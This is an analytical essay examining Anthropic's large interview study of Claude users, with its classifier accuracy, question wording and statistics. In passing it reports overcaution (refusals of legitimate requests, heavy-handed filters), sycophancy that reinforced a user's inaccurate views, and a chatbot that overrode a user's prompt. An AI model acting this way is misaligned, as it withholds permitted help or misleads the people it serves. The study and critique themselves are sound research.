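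In both published transcripts, a worry came up only at the very end, when Claude asked whether the interviewee had anything to add. The app developer told a story about a chatbot that made a spiral of worry worse, and the second interviewee complained that chatbots flatter people too much. A count based only on the question about concerns would miss both.

For the other harms that appear in both charts, the difference is much smaller:

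| Harm | Answers to the concerns question | Anywhere in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | 37% |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | 17% |
| Dependence on AI | 11.2% | 12% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% | 18% |

The figure in the last row falls, even though Claude searched more of the interview, because the definitions also differ. The first column includes inequality, stagnant wages and damage to the economy in general, while the second covers only economic displacement, such as losing work to AI. The definitions also differ slightly in the row on dependence, where the first column includes loneliness and compulsive use and the second covers emotional dependence.

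The first column is better for ranking worries, since all its figures come from the same question. The 37% is the better estimate of how many interviewees found AI's errors a problem, but it may still be too low, because people who are used to checking everything may not mention the problem.

### Checking Claude's coding against human readers

The accuracy of these percentages depends on whether Claude classifies transcripts roughly as a careful person would. *Compacting* quotes the appendix as describing the classifiers as "hand-validated", meaning that people compared some of Claude's classifications with their own reading. Anthropic did not include the results in the main text, and neither newsletter essay mentions an agreement rate.

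Anthropic did report agreement rates for an earlier study of emotional conversations with Claude. Human readers and Claude agreed in 93.9% of cases on whether a conversation was really a request to create content, in 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and in 84.3% on what type of emotional conversation it was. The team also tested its sentiment classifier on film reviews, and it correctly identified 92.4% of them as positive or negative. These figures are little evidence of how accurately the 81,000 interviews were classified, because the interviews involved other categories and longer, more mixed material in 70 languages. They do suggest that agreement falls as the judgment becomes subtler, and choosing one of nine visions for a person who mentioned three is a fairly subtle judgment.

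High agreement can also coexist with a wrong percentage, especially for a rare category. Suppose 10% of people really hold some worry. The classifier finds 90 out of every 100 of them, and wrongly assigns the worry to 5 out of every 100 people who don't hold it. The reported share is then

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135,

or 13.5%, more than a third too high, even though the classifier is right about 94.5% of the interviews. With the same error rates, a worry that half of the interviewees hold would come out at 47.5%, which is nearly correct. These error rates are invented. But six of the thirteen main concerns lie between 10% and 13.1%, so modest errors could easily change their order. Unreliability's place at the top is safer, with a lead of more than four points over jobs and the economy.

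Anthropic could find such errors by hand-checking each category separately and in several languages, but one overall agreement rate would not be enough to reveal them.

### The correction of 19 March

The day after publication, Anthropic changed one sentence from "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively" to "Globally, 67% of interviewees expressed net positive sentiment toward AI". The company said it made the change to describe the method more precisely.

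The correction limited the figure to interviewees and changed the wording from what people think to what they expressed. The new wording fits a score that Claude inferred from a conversation. The lawyer in Israel might well object to being called either positive or negative about AI.

The 67% is still described with the word "globally", but each interview counts equally in it, so North America and Western Europe, which supplied almost half of the interviews, have far more weight than their share of the world's population.

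A chart comparing regions gives an average of 33% for "negative sentiment", which is everyone outside the 67% counted as positive. Transcripts that scored 4, the midpoint of the scale, therefore appear to count as negative. The 33% is best read as the share of interviewees who were not clearly positive, including those who were undecided.

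## What users said they want from AI, and whether they get it

Anthropic sorted people's wishes into nine visions, counting each interviewee once, under their main wish.

| Vision | What the person wants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | To hand over routine tasks and concentrate on harder, more meaningful work | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | To grow, heal or change their life, with AI as a guide, coach or companion | 13.7% |
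| Life management | Help with schedules, planning and everything they have to remember | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | To get time back from work and chores for family, friends, hobbies and rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | Economic security, or an income that frees them from money worries | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | Progress against poverty, disease, climate change or inequality | 9.4% |
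| Entrepreneurship | To start or expand a business without the staff it would normally need | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | A personal teacher for new skills and difficult subjects | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | To make the games, films, books or music they can imagine but can't yet produce | 5.6% |

Professional excellence is clearly first, leading by 5.1 points, or about 4,100 people. Second place is much less certain, because only about 160 people separate personal transformation from life management. Reading a few hundred transcripts slightly differently would swap the two.

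### Why work came first

The wish Anthropic calls "professional excellence" starts with getting rid of drudgery. One American healthcare worker received 100 to 150 text messages a day from doctors and nurses and spent much of their effort on documentation. After AI took over some of that work, they had more patience with the nurses and more time to explain things to patients' families. A software engineer in Mexico also works faster with AI and now leaves on time to pick up the kids from school. Only the healthcare worker's saved time went back into the job, and Anthropic published that story under professional excellence and the engineer's under "time freedom."

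Anthropic thinks wishes about work ranked first because people use AI heavily for work. This fits the usage logs, in which about 46% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 were for work. The opening question about people's last use of a chatbot may also have led more people to mention work, because someone who has just described coding for a startup is already thinking about their job. But people who use Claude only through an employer's account couldn't take part, and they would presumably have had more wishes about work than most.

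Professional excellence and entrepreneurship together account for only 27.5% of interviewees, well below work's share of the chats. The two figures needn't match, since one counts people and the other counts conversations, but Claude's follow-up questions probably also explain part of the gap.

### From work to life outside it

According to Anthropic, many people first wished for productivity, then talked about life outside work when Claude asked what their wish would make possible. For example, a wish to automate emails became a wish for more time with family. A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less brain power on clients' problems and have time to read more books. An office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

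The 18.8% therefore counts people whose main wish was still about work after Claude had asked what lay behind it. A form with only the magic-wand question would probably have produced a higher figure. Anthropic reported that "many" people moved on from a wish about work, but not how many. If, hypothetically, half of the people under time freedom had started with such a wish, professional excellence would have stood at about 24% on first answers. Anthropic could find out without new interviews by having Claude classify the first answers separately and comparing the two rankings.

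It is less clear what the shift in answers means. Claude's question may have brought out what people had wanted all along. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* took it that way, describing a surface answer that concealed a deeper one. But people may have named something nobler than email simply because the question called for it.

Decent evidence supports the first reading. People naturally name a task when asked what AI could help with, and they may not think the reason is worth typing until someone asks. The Colombian worker also described an evening that had already happened, so the answer was more than a nice sentiment offered to an interviewer.

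Another example comes from *AI Interview* (2025), a transcript posted by a man who has written science fiction stories for 20 years and wanted an AI collaborator that could remember all of them. Claude asked twice what that would open up for him as a writer, and both times he talked about writing, which is all a one-line form would have recorded. Near the end, Claude asked what preserving that continuity would mean to him. Without being asked about his age or memory, he answered that he was an old man facing cognitive decline, and that an assistant able to keep track of his old stories was "a bright prospect".

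Claude's wording in other interviews gives more support to the second reading. In *Interview with Claude* (2025), a visual effects artist wanted an assistant that would act without being asked and further their interests, passions and career. Claude asked what this would make possible "beyond just better planning" and what "the larger hope" was. The phrase "beyond just" implies that the first answer wasn't big enough. The artist still gave practical answers, such as reminders, an up-to-date calendar and groceries. Claude then proposed a deeper goal itself, freeing up mental bandwidth for the work that really mattered to them, and when it asked if that sounded right, the artist said "yeah".

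The artist's agreement is weak evidence that Claude's summary was right, since it is easier to accept a flattering one than to correct it. But the artist then described how hard life is with ADHD and how much they wanted real help with it, which Claude hadn't suggested. So Claude supplied one aim and uncovered another in the same exchange. Claude's suggestion also turned the conversation towards work, when the artist had just been talking about groceries.

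Claude sometimes also chose which wish to pursue. In *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*, the user austegard.com's grand wish was for a "co-brain" like Jarvis, the AI assistant in the Iron Man films, that would remember all their ideas and conversations. Their mundane wish was for AI to restock the fridge, do the dishes and fold the laundry. Claude said it would focus on the co-brain "for a moment" and did not return to the chores. The transcript to be classified therefore contains a long discussion of the co-brain and one line about chores, regardless of which wish the user would have picked if forced to choose.

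None of the five interviewees quoted so far moved from talking about work to talking about family or leisure. The app developer in *anthropic research subject #80,508* went the other way, from wanting help with organising and planning to the quality of the work they could produce with it. Five English-speaking users who chose to post their interviews can't show how common any of this was, but their answers show that the question didn't lead everyone in the same direction.

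Asking people why they want something also creates a problem, even if every answer is sincere, because their final answer depends partly on how many times Claude asks. That number varied in the published transcripts. Someone might want AI to write emails so they can finish work earlier, and want to finish earlier so they can see their children. Those two answers belong to different categories. Market researchers call this kind of questioning laddering, and use it to get from a product's features to the customer's values. If the interviewer keeps asking, many people will arrive at family, health or peace of mind.

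An experiment on political opinions suggests that an AI's follow-up questions can get people to say more, but can also change their answers. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, randomly assigned 2,243 US adults to five versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs. Some people only ticked boxes. Others also got a standard written question asking why they held their view, or talked to an AI interviewer that could ask up to three follow-ups. The AI interviews produced more reasons, and more specific ones. But when people ticked a box, explained their view to the AI and then answered the same question again, their answers tended to move further from the middle of the scale.

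The AI in that experiment had instructions not to ask leading questions, so explaining an answer may be enough to change it. The results are preliminary and measure how strongly people hold a political opinion; people's wishes for their own lives may not shift in the same way. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an answer given after a follow-up question is truer than the one before it.

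The follow-ups may not have been necessary to get personal answers. A commenter on *What do you want from AI?* reported running large studies inside products with simple open-ended questions and also getting intensely personal replies. Anthropic had no comparison group that filled out a plain form, so we can't tell from its data how much the conversation added.

The follow-up probably revealed real reasons in many interviews, because people who are short of time usually have something they want the time for. But the ranking depends on where the questioning stopped. The 18.8% figure leaves out many users who want AI's help with their work but were counted under time freedom because they want it for a different reason.

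### How the nine visions group together

Anthropic condenses the visions into a few broader desires. It describes roughly a third as making room for life, a quarter as doing better work and a fifth as becoming a better person, with a smaller share wanting to make something or fix the world. The arithmetic works if the visions are grouped like this:

| Broader desire | Visions | Total |
|---|---|---|
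| Making room for life | Life management 13.5%, time freedom 11.1%, financial independence 9.7% | 34.3% |
| Doing better work | Professional excellence 18.8%, entrepreneurship 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Becoming someone better | Personal transformation 13.7%, learning and growth 8.4% | 22.1% |
| Making something or fixing the world | Societal transformation 9.4%, creative expression 5.6% | 15.0% |

With this grouping, work falls from first place to second, but the order depends on where financial independence is placed. Anthropic's definition of that vision includes passive income and escaping economic constraints, which sound like making room for life, but also building a business, which sounds like entrepreneurship. One entrepreneur in Honduras imagined relaxing while AI did the work and built the wealth. If financial independence is moved to the work group, work leads making room for life by 37.2%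 to 24.6%.

Neither version is wrong, because a person who wants money in order to stop worrying about it has a wish about both work and life, and the coding allows only one. Anthropic's broader conclusion, that most people want AI to help them live better and not just work faster, doesn't depend on the exact totals, because even with financial independence counted in the work group, more than 60% of interviewees had a main wish that wasn't about work or money.

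Life management covers two different needs. Some people wanted relief from ordinary administration. A manager in Denmark said that if AI carried the mental load, it would give back "undivided attention". Others had trouble with executive function, the abilities people use to plan, stay focused and finish what they start. They described AI as external scaffolding for memory and follow-through. For this second group, AI may determine whether a task gets done at all, not just how much effort it takes.

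### Personal and societal transformation

Personal transformation is the most mixed of the nine visions. Anthropic gave shares for four of the wishes inside it:

| Wish within personal transformation | Share of the category | Approximate share of all interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive partnership and collaboration | 24% | 3.3% |
| Support with mental health | 21% | 2.9% |
| Support with physical health | 8% | 1.1% |
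| Romantic connection with AI | 5% | 0.7% |

If nobody is counted twice, these add up to 58% of the category. The definition also covers self-understanding, changing one's behaviour and companionship, which presumably make up much of the rest. One interviewee in Hungary said that AI had modelled emotional intelligence, and that they could then behave the same way with people.

About 2,300 people mainly wanted support with mental health. That is a small share of the sample, but a lot of people to want this from a general-purpose chatbot. The count leaves out anyone who wanted such support but wanted something else more. Claude also asked people not to share health details, which may have lowered both health figures.

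The societal wishes were mostly about healthcare. People wanted AI to detect cancer earlier, speed up drug discovery or make care available to more people. Education came next, and people in low- and middle-income countries often hoped AI would make good teaching less dependent on wealth. They pointed to teacher shortages and the price of private tutors.

Many of these wishes came from personal experience. Anthropic found that people who hoped for medical progress had often lost relatives, lived with a chronic illness or watched someone close to them get a wrong or late diagnosis. A software engineer in Poland hoped that AI would help find a cure for their daughter's neural disorder. Anthropic printed this under societal transformation, which it defines as broad human flourishing "rather than personal gain", but the engineer's main concern was their daughter. So the 9.4% in this category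 includes some people who want something for themselves or their families that depends on wider change.

### Whether AI had taken a step towards the vision

The 81% who said that AI had taken a step towards what they wanted are everyone outside the second row of this table:

| What AI had done | What the category covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Much faster work and automated routine tasks | 32.0% |
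| AI hasn't delivered | Disappointing results, or a wish that AI can't yet meet or that the person hasn't used it for | 18.9% |
| Cognitive partnership | Brainstorming and working through problems together | 17.2% |
| Learning | Patient teaching of a new skill or subject | 9.9% |
| Technical accessibility | Building something that had been out of the person's reach | 8.7% |
| Research synthesis | Making sense of complex material or large amounts of information | 7.2% |
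| Emotional support | Comfort, personal advice or company without judgment | 6.1% |

Most of the productivity stories came from software developers describing how much more they could produce alone. One in the United States had cut a 173-day process to three days. But for 32.0% of interviewees, the step AI had taken towards their main wish was making them more productive, while only 27.5% had a main wish about work, so at least some people counted faster work as progress towards something else. For example, a software engineer in Japan found that AI had done a business task better than a person would, but remembered the day because they left on time to collect their daughter from daycare.

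Technical accessibility is a smaller category, but the change for each person is often larger. Someone who had owned a butcher's shop in Chile for more than 20 years, and had touched a computer only two or three times, started a new business with AI. An office worker in Ukraine who is mute built a text-to-speech bot with Claude and can now talk with friends almost in real time. These two people probably couldn't have done this without AI, whereas a developer who uses it to work twice as fast could have done the work anyway.

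Cognitive partnership, learning and emotional support together come to 33.2%, slightly more than productivity. People in all three categories tended to value AI for being patient, always available and nonjudgmental. A student in India, whose professor teaches 60 people and won't take many questions, asks AI the "dumb ones" at two in the morning.

The same qualities can do damage. A user in South Korea talked more to Claude when a friendship became strained, because Claude seemed to understand. "That's how I lost that friend," the user said, and called it a stupid choice. Anthropic published this among its stories of emotional support, and at the time the user may well have felt that AI was giving them what they wanted. A count of steps toward what people want includes such cases if the person describes some help, but it doesn't show whether they ended up better off. Anthropic took up that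 question in its later study of wellbeing.

### Why 81% is less impressive than it sounds

Anthropic titled its chart of these answers "Where AI has delivered on their vision", but Claude had asked only about a step toward that vision, which could be very small. The visual effects artist who wanted an assistant to run their life unprompted, for example, described useful help with one task, which they had to request. They had forgotten to start a render, the long computation that turns a project into finished images, so they logged in to their workstation from their phone while on a plane. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found the right file from what they could remember and started the render.

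In *what the ai*, the step is even less related to the wish. That person wanted a partner for the technical side of 3D modelling, but the step they named was help with finishing a software project when their motivation ran out. The answer isn't unreasonable, because both would let them make more games, but AI had done nothing for the 3D modelling. If Claude had asked "Can AI do this for you now?", both people would probably have said no.

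Claude also used the leading wording "Can you tell me about a time" in all five of these interviews, but at least one person resisted it. The user who wanted a co-brain replied "not in the way I'm asking for". They explained that Claude helped with immediate questions, but that saving notes by hand was tedious and Claude's memory feature drew faulty conclusions. Claude moved on without pressing for a success story. In another interview, Claude checked whether AI had contributed to a success. The artist first told the story of the render without mentioning AI, and Claude asked what role it had played.

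Among everyone who has ever tried a chatbot, including those who gave up, the share reporting a step toward what they want from AI is probably lower than 81%. The interviews were with Claude users, and few people keep using a chatbot that never helps with anything they care about. The 81% is also not a success rate for tasks, since a person with one good experience and fifty bad ones could truthfully say yes.

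For 18.9% of users, or about 15,200 people, AI hadn't helped with the thing they wanted most. They kept using it anyway, presumably because it was useful for something else. This group includes people who had tried AI and got inaccurate results, people who hadn't tried it for what they wanted, and people who wanted things that no chatbot can do. One person in Germany wanted AI to clean the windows and empty the dishwasher so that they could paint and write poetry, and complained that it was currently "exactly the other way around".

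## What users said they fear

About 89% of interviewees raised at least one worry when Claude asked whether AI could be developed in ways that would go against their vision or values. Anthropic's classifier sorted the worries into thirteen main concerns, which can overlap.

| Concern | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Invented facts, fake citations and other errors, and the work of checking for them | 26.7% |
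| Jobs and the economy | Lost jobs, stagnant wages, inequality and other harm to workers | 22.3% |
| Autonomy and agency | AI that decides without oversight, people who become passive, AI forced on people | 21.9% |
| Cognitive atrophy | Lost skills, weaker critical thinking, students who skip the learning | 16.3% |
| Governance | Missing laws, unclear liability when AI does harm, too little democratic oversight | 14.7% |
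| Misinformation | Deepfakes, propaganda, the loss of a shared reality | 13.6% |
| Surveillance and privacy | Mass surveillance, exploitation of personal data, authoritarian control | 13.1% |
| Malicious use | Hacking, scams and weapons, including biological and autonomous ones | 13.0% |
| Meaning and creativity | AI that takes over creative work or whatever gives life a purpose | 11.7% |
| Overrestriction | Excessive safety measures and paternalistic filters that block legitimate uses | 11.7% |
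| Wellbeing and dependency | Loneliness, compulsive use, a preference for AI companions over people | 11.2% |
| Sycophancy | AI that agrees too readily and encourages delusions when it should push back | 10.8% |
| Existential risk | AI that escapes human control or threatens humanity with extinction | 6.7% |

Smaller groups mentioned bias and discrimination (5%), intellectual property and data rights (4%), environmental costs (4%), harm to children and other vulnerable people (3%), democracy and political integrity (3%), and geopolitics (2%).

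Anthropic found that users' fears were more varied and concrete than their hopes. An employee in Brazil had to take photos to convince a chatbot that it was wrong. An office worker in the Netherlands feared that AI built for ads and spying would make everything around them "smart in a way that slightly works against me". Someone in Colombia who was once known for writing well in Spanish now wondered why anyone would spend time on it.

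Unreliability may rank first partly because the interviewees all use AI and so, as Kirchner points out, know what they are talking about. People who have never used a chatbot can still fear for their jobs, but they won't have received a fake citation from one. Jobs and autonomy come next, separated by only about 320 people.

### Reading shares that overlap

One answer can fit several categories. The app developer in *anthropic research subject #80,508* disliked tools that turn almost no input into impressive work, because such tools made careful instructions seem pointless. They also disliked tools that rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it. "If I'm not driving the conversation, why am I in it?" they asked. When Claude asked whether they had already seen anything like this, they mentioned people online who want autonomous systems to replace large parts of the economy. A coder could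 reasonably mark this answer as autonomy, meaning and jobs, so one person would be counted in three rows of the table.

Because each person could raise more than one concern, the percentages for the thirteen main concerns and the six smaller ones add up to about 215%, or 2.15 concerns per person. That is slightly less than the average of 2.3 that Anthropic reported.

The average of 2.3 most likely covers everyone and includes rarer concerns that Anthropic didn't list, since it gave the six smaller ones only as examples. In that case, the people who had any concerns had about 2.6 each. Rounding can't explain the difference between 2.15 and 2.3, because even if Anthropic had rounded every share down as far as possible, the total would be only 2.18, and an average has to be at least 2.25 to round to 2.3. If the average covered only the people who had a concern, it would be 2.4 (2.15 divided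 by 0.89), which is too high.

Because some people raised more than one concern, the table doesn't show how many raised at least one of any two. For unreliability and jobs, the share is between 26.7%, if everyone who mentioned jobs also mentioned unreliability, and 49.0%, if nobody mentioned both. It would be about 43% if the two concerns were unrelated.

The table also doesn't rank anyone's worries. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Unreliability Top Concern Among Users, Reveals Anthropic Study* reported that about 27% of respondents were "most anxious" about AI's mistakes. That figure is the share who raised unreliability in answer to this question. Claude's set questions didn't ask people which worry was greatest, and Anthropic noted, as the article also mentions, that unreliability often came up alongside other concerns and not as the primary one.

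The categories also overlap. Under misinformation, Anthropic quotes an American who complained that when an assistant sounds sure but is often wrong, it creates a permanent "fact-check tax". The complaint fits Anthropic's definition of unreliability at least as well, because that definition includes the burden of checking. If the classifier coded the answer only as misinformation rather than as both, the count for unreliability is one too low.

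### Why the most common worry isn't the best predictor

More people worried about unreliability than about jobs and the economy, but worry about jobs was the strongest predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that jobs are the most salient issue for people.

A common concern can be a weak predictor of people's attitudes to AI, because its predictive power depends on how much the attitudes of those who raise it differ from everyone else's. Suppose that 55% of the people who worry about jobs are positive about AI, compared with 70% of the rest, and that the figures for unreliability are 64% and 68%. (All four numbers are invented, but each pair is consistent with the published overall figure of 67%.) Unreliability would still be the more common worry, but knowing that someone worries about jobs would be far more useful for guessing their attitude.

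A difference like this is plausible because enthusiasts complain about errors too. People who use AI all day run into more errors than occasional users do. They can check the output or avoid using AI for tasks it gets wrong, but these precautions don't protect them from being laid off.

Part of the link could come from the scoring. Claude scored sentiment from the same transcript in which people described their worries, so a long passage about layoffs could directly lower the score. Any worry might lower it somewhat, but describing the loss of a livelihood probably sounds gloomier than describing fake citations.

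How common a worry is also affects its correlation with sentiment. If a share *p* of people raise a concern, and their average sentiment differs from everyone else's by *d*, the correlation is *d* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / *s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of sentiment. The square root is 0.42 for jobs and 0.25 for existential risk. Even if both fears went with the same drop in sentiment, the correlation for existential risk would be 40% weaker because fewer people raised it. Anthropic's main text ranks jobs first without giving the measure or the size of the effect. So the finding is good evidence that worry about jobs matters most for explaining differences in sentiment across the whole sample, but weaker evidence that it has the strongest effect on the people who have it.

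The category is also broad, since it combines fear for one's own job with worry about inequality in general. In its later economic analysis, Anthropic separately counted people who thought their own role was at risk.

### Too restricted and too agreeable

About 9,400 people worried that AI is too restricted, and about 8,700 that it is too agreeable. One American thought the danger was AI becoming "too timid, too smoothed". Another said that Claude had reinforced their inaccurate view of family problems and should have been more critical.

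The two complaints are mostly about different behaviour, so the nearly equal numbers probably don't show on their own that the balance is about right. A chatbot can refuse a nurse's reasonable question about an overdose and then praise a hopeless business plan, and fixing one fault needn't make the other worse. The American who feared a timid AI also described it as too optimised for avoiding discomfort, which could just as well describe an AI that flatters its users.

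People are probably also more likely to notice a refusal than flattery, because a refusal is obvious and flattery works best on those who don't recognise it. The 10.8% figure for flattery therefore probably understates the problem more than the 11.7% figure for refusals does.

The complaints do conflict when someone is upset and wants to talk. A chatbot that goes along with everything may make things worse, but a person who only wanted to think aloud will find it patronising if it cuts the conversation short or keeps recommending a therapist. A chatbot had worsened the app developer's spiral of worry, yet when Claude asked how AI should be designed to prevent such harm, the developer warned that safety systems could be "unnecessarily heavy handed". They hoped mainly for a cultural change in how people understand chatbots, though they wanted complete protection for users under 18. Treating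 groups differently would help an AI company with this problem, provided it can tell who is under 18 or in a fragile state.

Anthropic has since measured how often Claude is sycophantic when people ask it for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

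Anthropic then identified situations in which Claude tended to flatter people about their relationships and used them to create artificial training conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models trained this way, was sycophantic half as often in relationship guidance as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and also improved in other areas. So training can reduce sycophancy considerably. But none of the classifier's four criteria would detect refusals of legitimate requests, so the improvement isn't evidence either way about overrestriction.

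### The people with no concerns

About 11% of interviewees expressed no concern. They tended to see AI as a neutral tool or to be confident that people would adapt and solve any problems it caused.

People can hold either view and still think AI can do harm. Someone who calls AI a neutral tool may worry a lot about what people will do with it without blaming the technology, and those who trust in adaptation expect problems to adapt to. Other people may have had nothing to say because of how Claude asked. If they only wanted help with their calendar, they may not have been able to think of a way of developing AI that would interfere with that.

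The 11% could also be too low. Anthropic excluded people who didn't answer the question, and some of them may have skipped it because nothing worried them.

### Why so few people mentioned extinction

Existential risk was the least common of the thirteen fears, at 6.7% of users, or about 5,400 people. The essay *What do you want from AI?* contrasts this with the attention AI experts give to superintelligence, and argues that the mismatch should embarrass those who have treated AI safety mainly as a problem of containing machines.

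The figure can't support that much, because it counts the people who thought of extinction unprompted, in a conversation about their own wishes. A question that refers back to a personal wish brings smaller threats to mind first, even though human extinction would certainly be contrary to anyone's vision. Claude also asked about ways of developing AI, which suits complaints about bad design better than the view that nobody should build superintelligence at all. When Claude asked the app developer whether they had already experienced anything like what they feared, the question led further away from extinction, which nobody has experienced.

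Asking people about a list of concerns avoids some of these problems. For example, Travis M.'s *Study Report* asked people in the United States how worried they were about each of 16 concerns. A list usually produces higher figures than an open question because it reminds people of dangers they would not have thought of. It can also lead people to claim worries they never had before. The 6.7% is therefore best read as the share of users who had extinction or loss of control on their minds, and the share who would call it a serious danger if asked could be much larger.

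Some related fears are in other rows of the table. AI that makes decisions without oversight comes under autonomy, and a pandemic started with AI's help would come under malicious use. Some users had thought about superintelligence and dismissed it. The app developer considered language models a stepping stone at best, with "a lot more human work between here and digital God".

Claude didn't ask people how likely or how bad they thought each outcome was. A worry about fake citations counts the same as a worry about the end of humanity, so the ranking is a poor guide to which problem most deserves attention.

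### What the answers owe to 2025

People answered in December 2025, and some were describing much older systems. The chatbot that had encouraged the app developer's spiral, for example, dated from "a couple years ago". The share of people who raised unreliability is among the likeliest to have changed since, because unreliability depends more directly on the current models than most of the other concerns do. That share may not have fallen even if models make fewer mistakes on any given task, because people tend to give a better model harder work and check it less, so the remaining mistakes can do them more harm.

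The app developer reread the interview three months later and was surprised by how little their thinking had changed. They were using AI more than ever for research. When it failed them, it was almost always because they had been lazy or because it "decided it knew better than my prompt".

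## Hopes and fears in the same person

Some people fear the same thing they want from AI, like the lawyer in Israel who used it to review contracts. Anthropic calls this pattern "light and shade", meaning that the same capability can both help and harm people. The company concluded that hope and alarm about AI exist together within each person rather than dividing people into camps. The app developer who posted *anthropic research subject #80,508* felt much the same way, but called "light and shade" "a polite way of saying nobody knows" how AI will turn out.

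Anthropic measured five tensions, each pairing a benefit with a competing harm. Claude searched the whole of each interview for both sides and judged whether the person had experienced each one or only expected it. Seeing it happen to someone else counted as firsthand experience, but reading about it in the news didn't.

| Benefit or harm | Mentioned it | Had seen it | Expected it | Firsthand share of mentions |
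|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| Cognitive atrophy | 17% | 8% | 9% | 46% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | 3% | 88% |
| Unreliability | 37% | 29% | 8% | 79% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | 3% | about 80% |
| Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% | 7% | about 40% |
| Time-saving | 50% | 37% | 13% | about 75% |
| Illusory productivity | 18% | 17% | 1% | about 95% |
| Economic empowerment | 28% | 19% | 9% | about 70% |
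| Economic displacement | 18% | 4% | 14% | about 20% |

(Anthropic published the first four figures in the last column. The others follow from its rounded shares and could be a few points off.)

### What people had seen and what they only expected

According to Anthropic, the benefits are mostly grounded in experience, while the harms tend to be hypothetical. This is true of all five benefits. It is also true of dependence and displacement, and only barely of atrophy, but most people who mentioned unreliability or illusory productivity had experienced it themselves.

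Illusory productivity is Anthropic's term for time that AI appears to save but doesn't, because checking the output uses it up or because employers and clients start to expect more. A freelance software engineer in France said that the ratio of work to rest hadn't changed at all, and that "you just have to run faster and faster to stay in place". Nearly everyone who mentioned this harm had experienced it, probably because it is harder to imagine before trying AI than job loss, which has been widely written about.

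Anthropic suggests that people speak from experience about personal and immediate effects, and speculate about systemic or long-term ones. How quickly a harm shows up seems to matter most. A user can discover a made-up fact the same afternoon, but losing a skill takes months, and losing a job depends on what an employer decides. Anthropic rightly adds that the speculative fears reflect how early AI adoption still is and don't show what its eventual impact will be. So we can't use the 4% who had seen displacement by December 2025 to predict how many will see it later.

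People who have stopped thinking things through may not realise it, so the 8% figure for those who had seen atrophy is probably too low.

### The groups that stand out

Teachers were the most likely to have seen cognitive atrophy, at 24%, three times the average. The figure was 19% for academics and 16% for students. Anthropic presumes that the educators saw it in their students. More than half of the students interviewed had also learned something with AI, the highest rate of any group. Someone in South Korea said they got excellent grades by memorising AI's answers, and reproached themselves for that more than for anything else.

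Among tradespeople, 45% reported learning benefits, the second-highest share, yet only 4% had seen atrophy. Self-employed researchers and people who weren't working showed a similar pattern. Anthropic infers that AI may help learning most when people choose to learn, and that people in institutions are more likely to use it as a shortcut.

This could well be true, but other differences between the groups would produce similar numbers. A teacher with perhaps a hundred students needs to see only one or two who have stopped thinking to report atrophy, whereas an electrician is mostly judging from their own experience. AI also can't do the wiring, so the electrician's main skill isn't at risk. The students interviewed are better evidence for Anthropic's view, because they were presumably talking mostly about themselves, and they reported atrophy at four times the tradespeople's rate.

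Unreliability is the only harm that more people mentioned than the competing benefit, which is better decision-making. A parent in Brazil used AI to work out which condition their son had after several confusing diagnoses. An American researcher got caught in "a large, slow hallucination" of consistent, confident and subtly wrong answers. People in law, finance, government and healthcare described both relying on AI's judgment and suffering from its mistakes at nearly twice the average rate. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced this unreliability themselves, but lawyers were also the most likely to say AI had actually helped them make decisions. AI needn't be worse at law than at other subjects for lawyers to report more errors, because they have to look up the cases they cite and so find errors that other people would miss.

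Emotional support and dependence came up least often. People who weren't working were twice as likely as average to raise the subject, and twice as likely to describe experiencing dependence. Healthcare professionals also mentioned both support and dependence unusually often, and talked about using Claude for emotional support at twice the rate of other professionals. An office worker in Argentina turned to AI at three in the morning, when no psychologist was available, to get through the wait for medication to work. A graduate student in the United States had begun telling Claude things they couldn't tell their partner, and said it felt like "an emotional affair".

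The self-employed were the most likely to mention both time saved and time lost. Anthropic attributes this to their having no institution to shield them from the new pace, so they experience both the gains and the pressure. They may also notice these effects more, because a freelancer can see whether a saved hour went to rest or to another client's job, while an employee on fixed hours may never find out where it went.

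The economic benefits were the most unevenly spread. Independent workers reported real economic empowerment more often (47%) than institutional employees (14%), and employees with side projects reported it most often (58%). Worry about displacement was fairly even across kinds of job. Anthropic calls freelancers "the exposed middle". Among freelance creatives, 23% had benefited economically from AI and 17% had experienced precarity because of it. One writer in the United States had lost a job to AI.

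Anthropic seems to define empowerment generously, though. One of its examples is a healthcare worker who launched an app with Claude's help, but the published quotation doesn't mention any income from it. Anthropic also argues that people's economic optimism is well calibrated, because people are most excited in the occupations with the most real gains. But about two thirds of the people who mentioned empowerment had already experienced it, so they appear in both counts, and the two patterns would look alike even if everyone else's hopes were badly wrong.

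Anthropic's main text doesn't give the size of each occupational group, so it is hard to know how reliable a figure like the tradespeople's 4% is.

### Where "three times" comes from

Anthropic reports that someone who values emotional support from AI is three times more likely to also fear becoming dependent on it. The figure is based on how often the same person mentioned both, compared with what would be expected by chance.

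Support came up in 16% of interviews and dependence in 12%, which adds up to 28%. But only 22% of interviewees raised either one. The extra 6% comes from counting some people twice, so about 6% of interviewees mentioned both. If the two subjects had nothing to do with each other, 12% of the 16% would have mentioned both, or 1.9%. Six is about three times 1.9. For every 1,000 interviewees, the numbers look roughly like this:

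| | Mentioned dependence | Didn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned support | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Didn't mention support | 60 | 780 | 840 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

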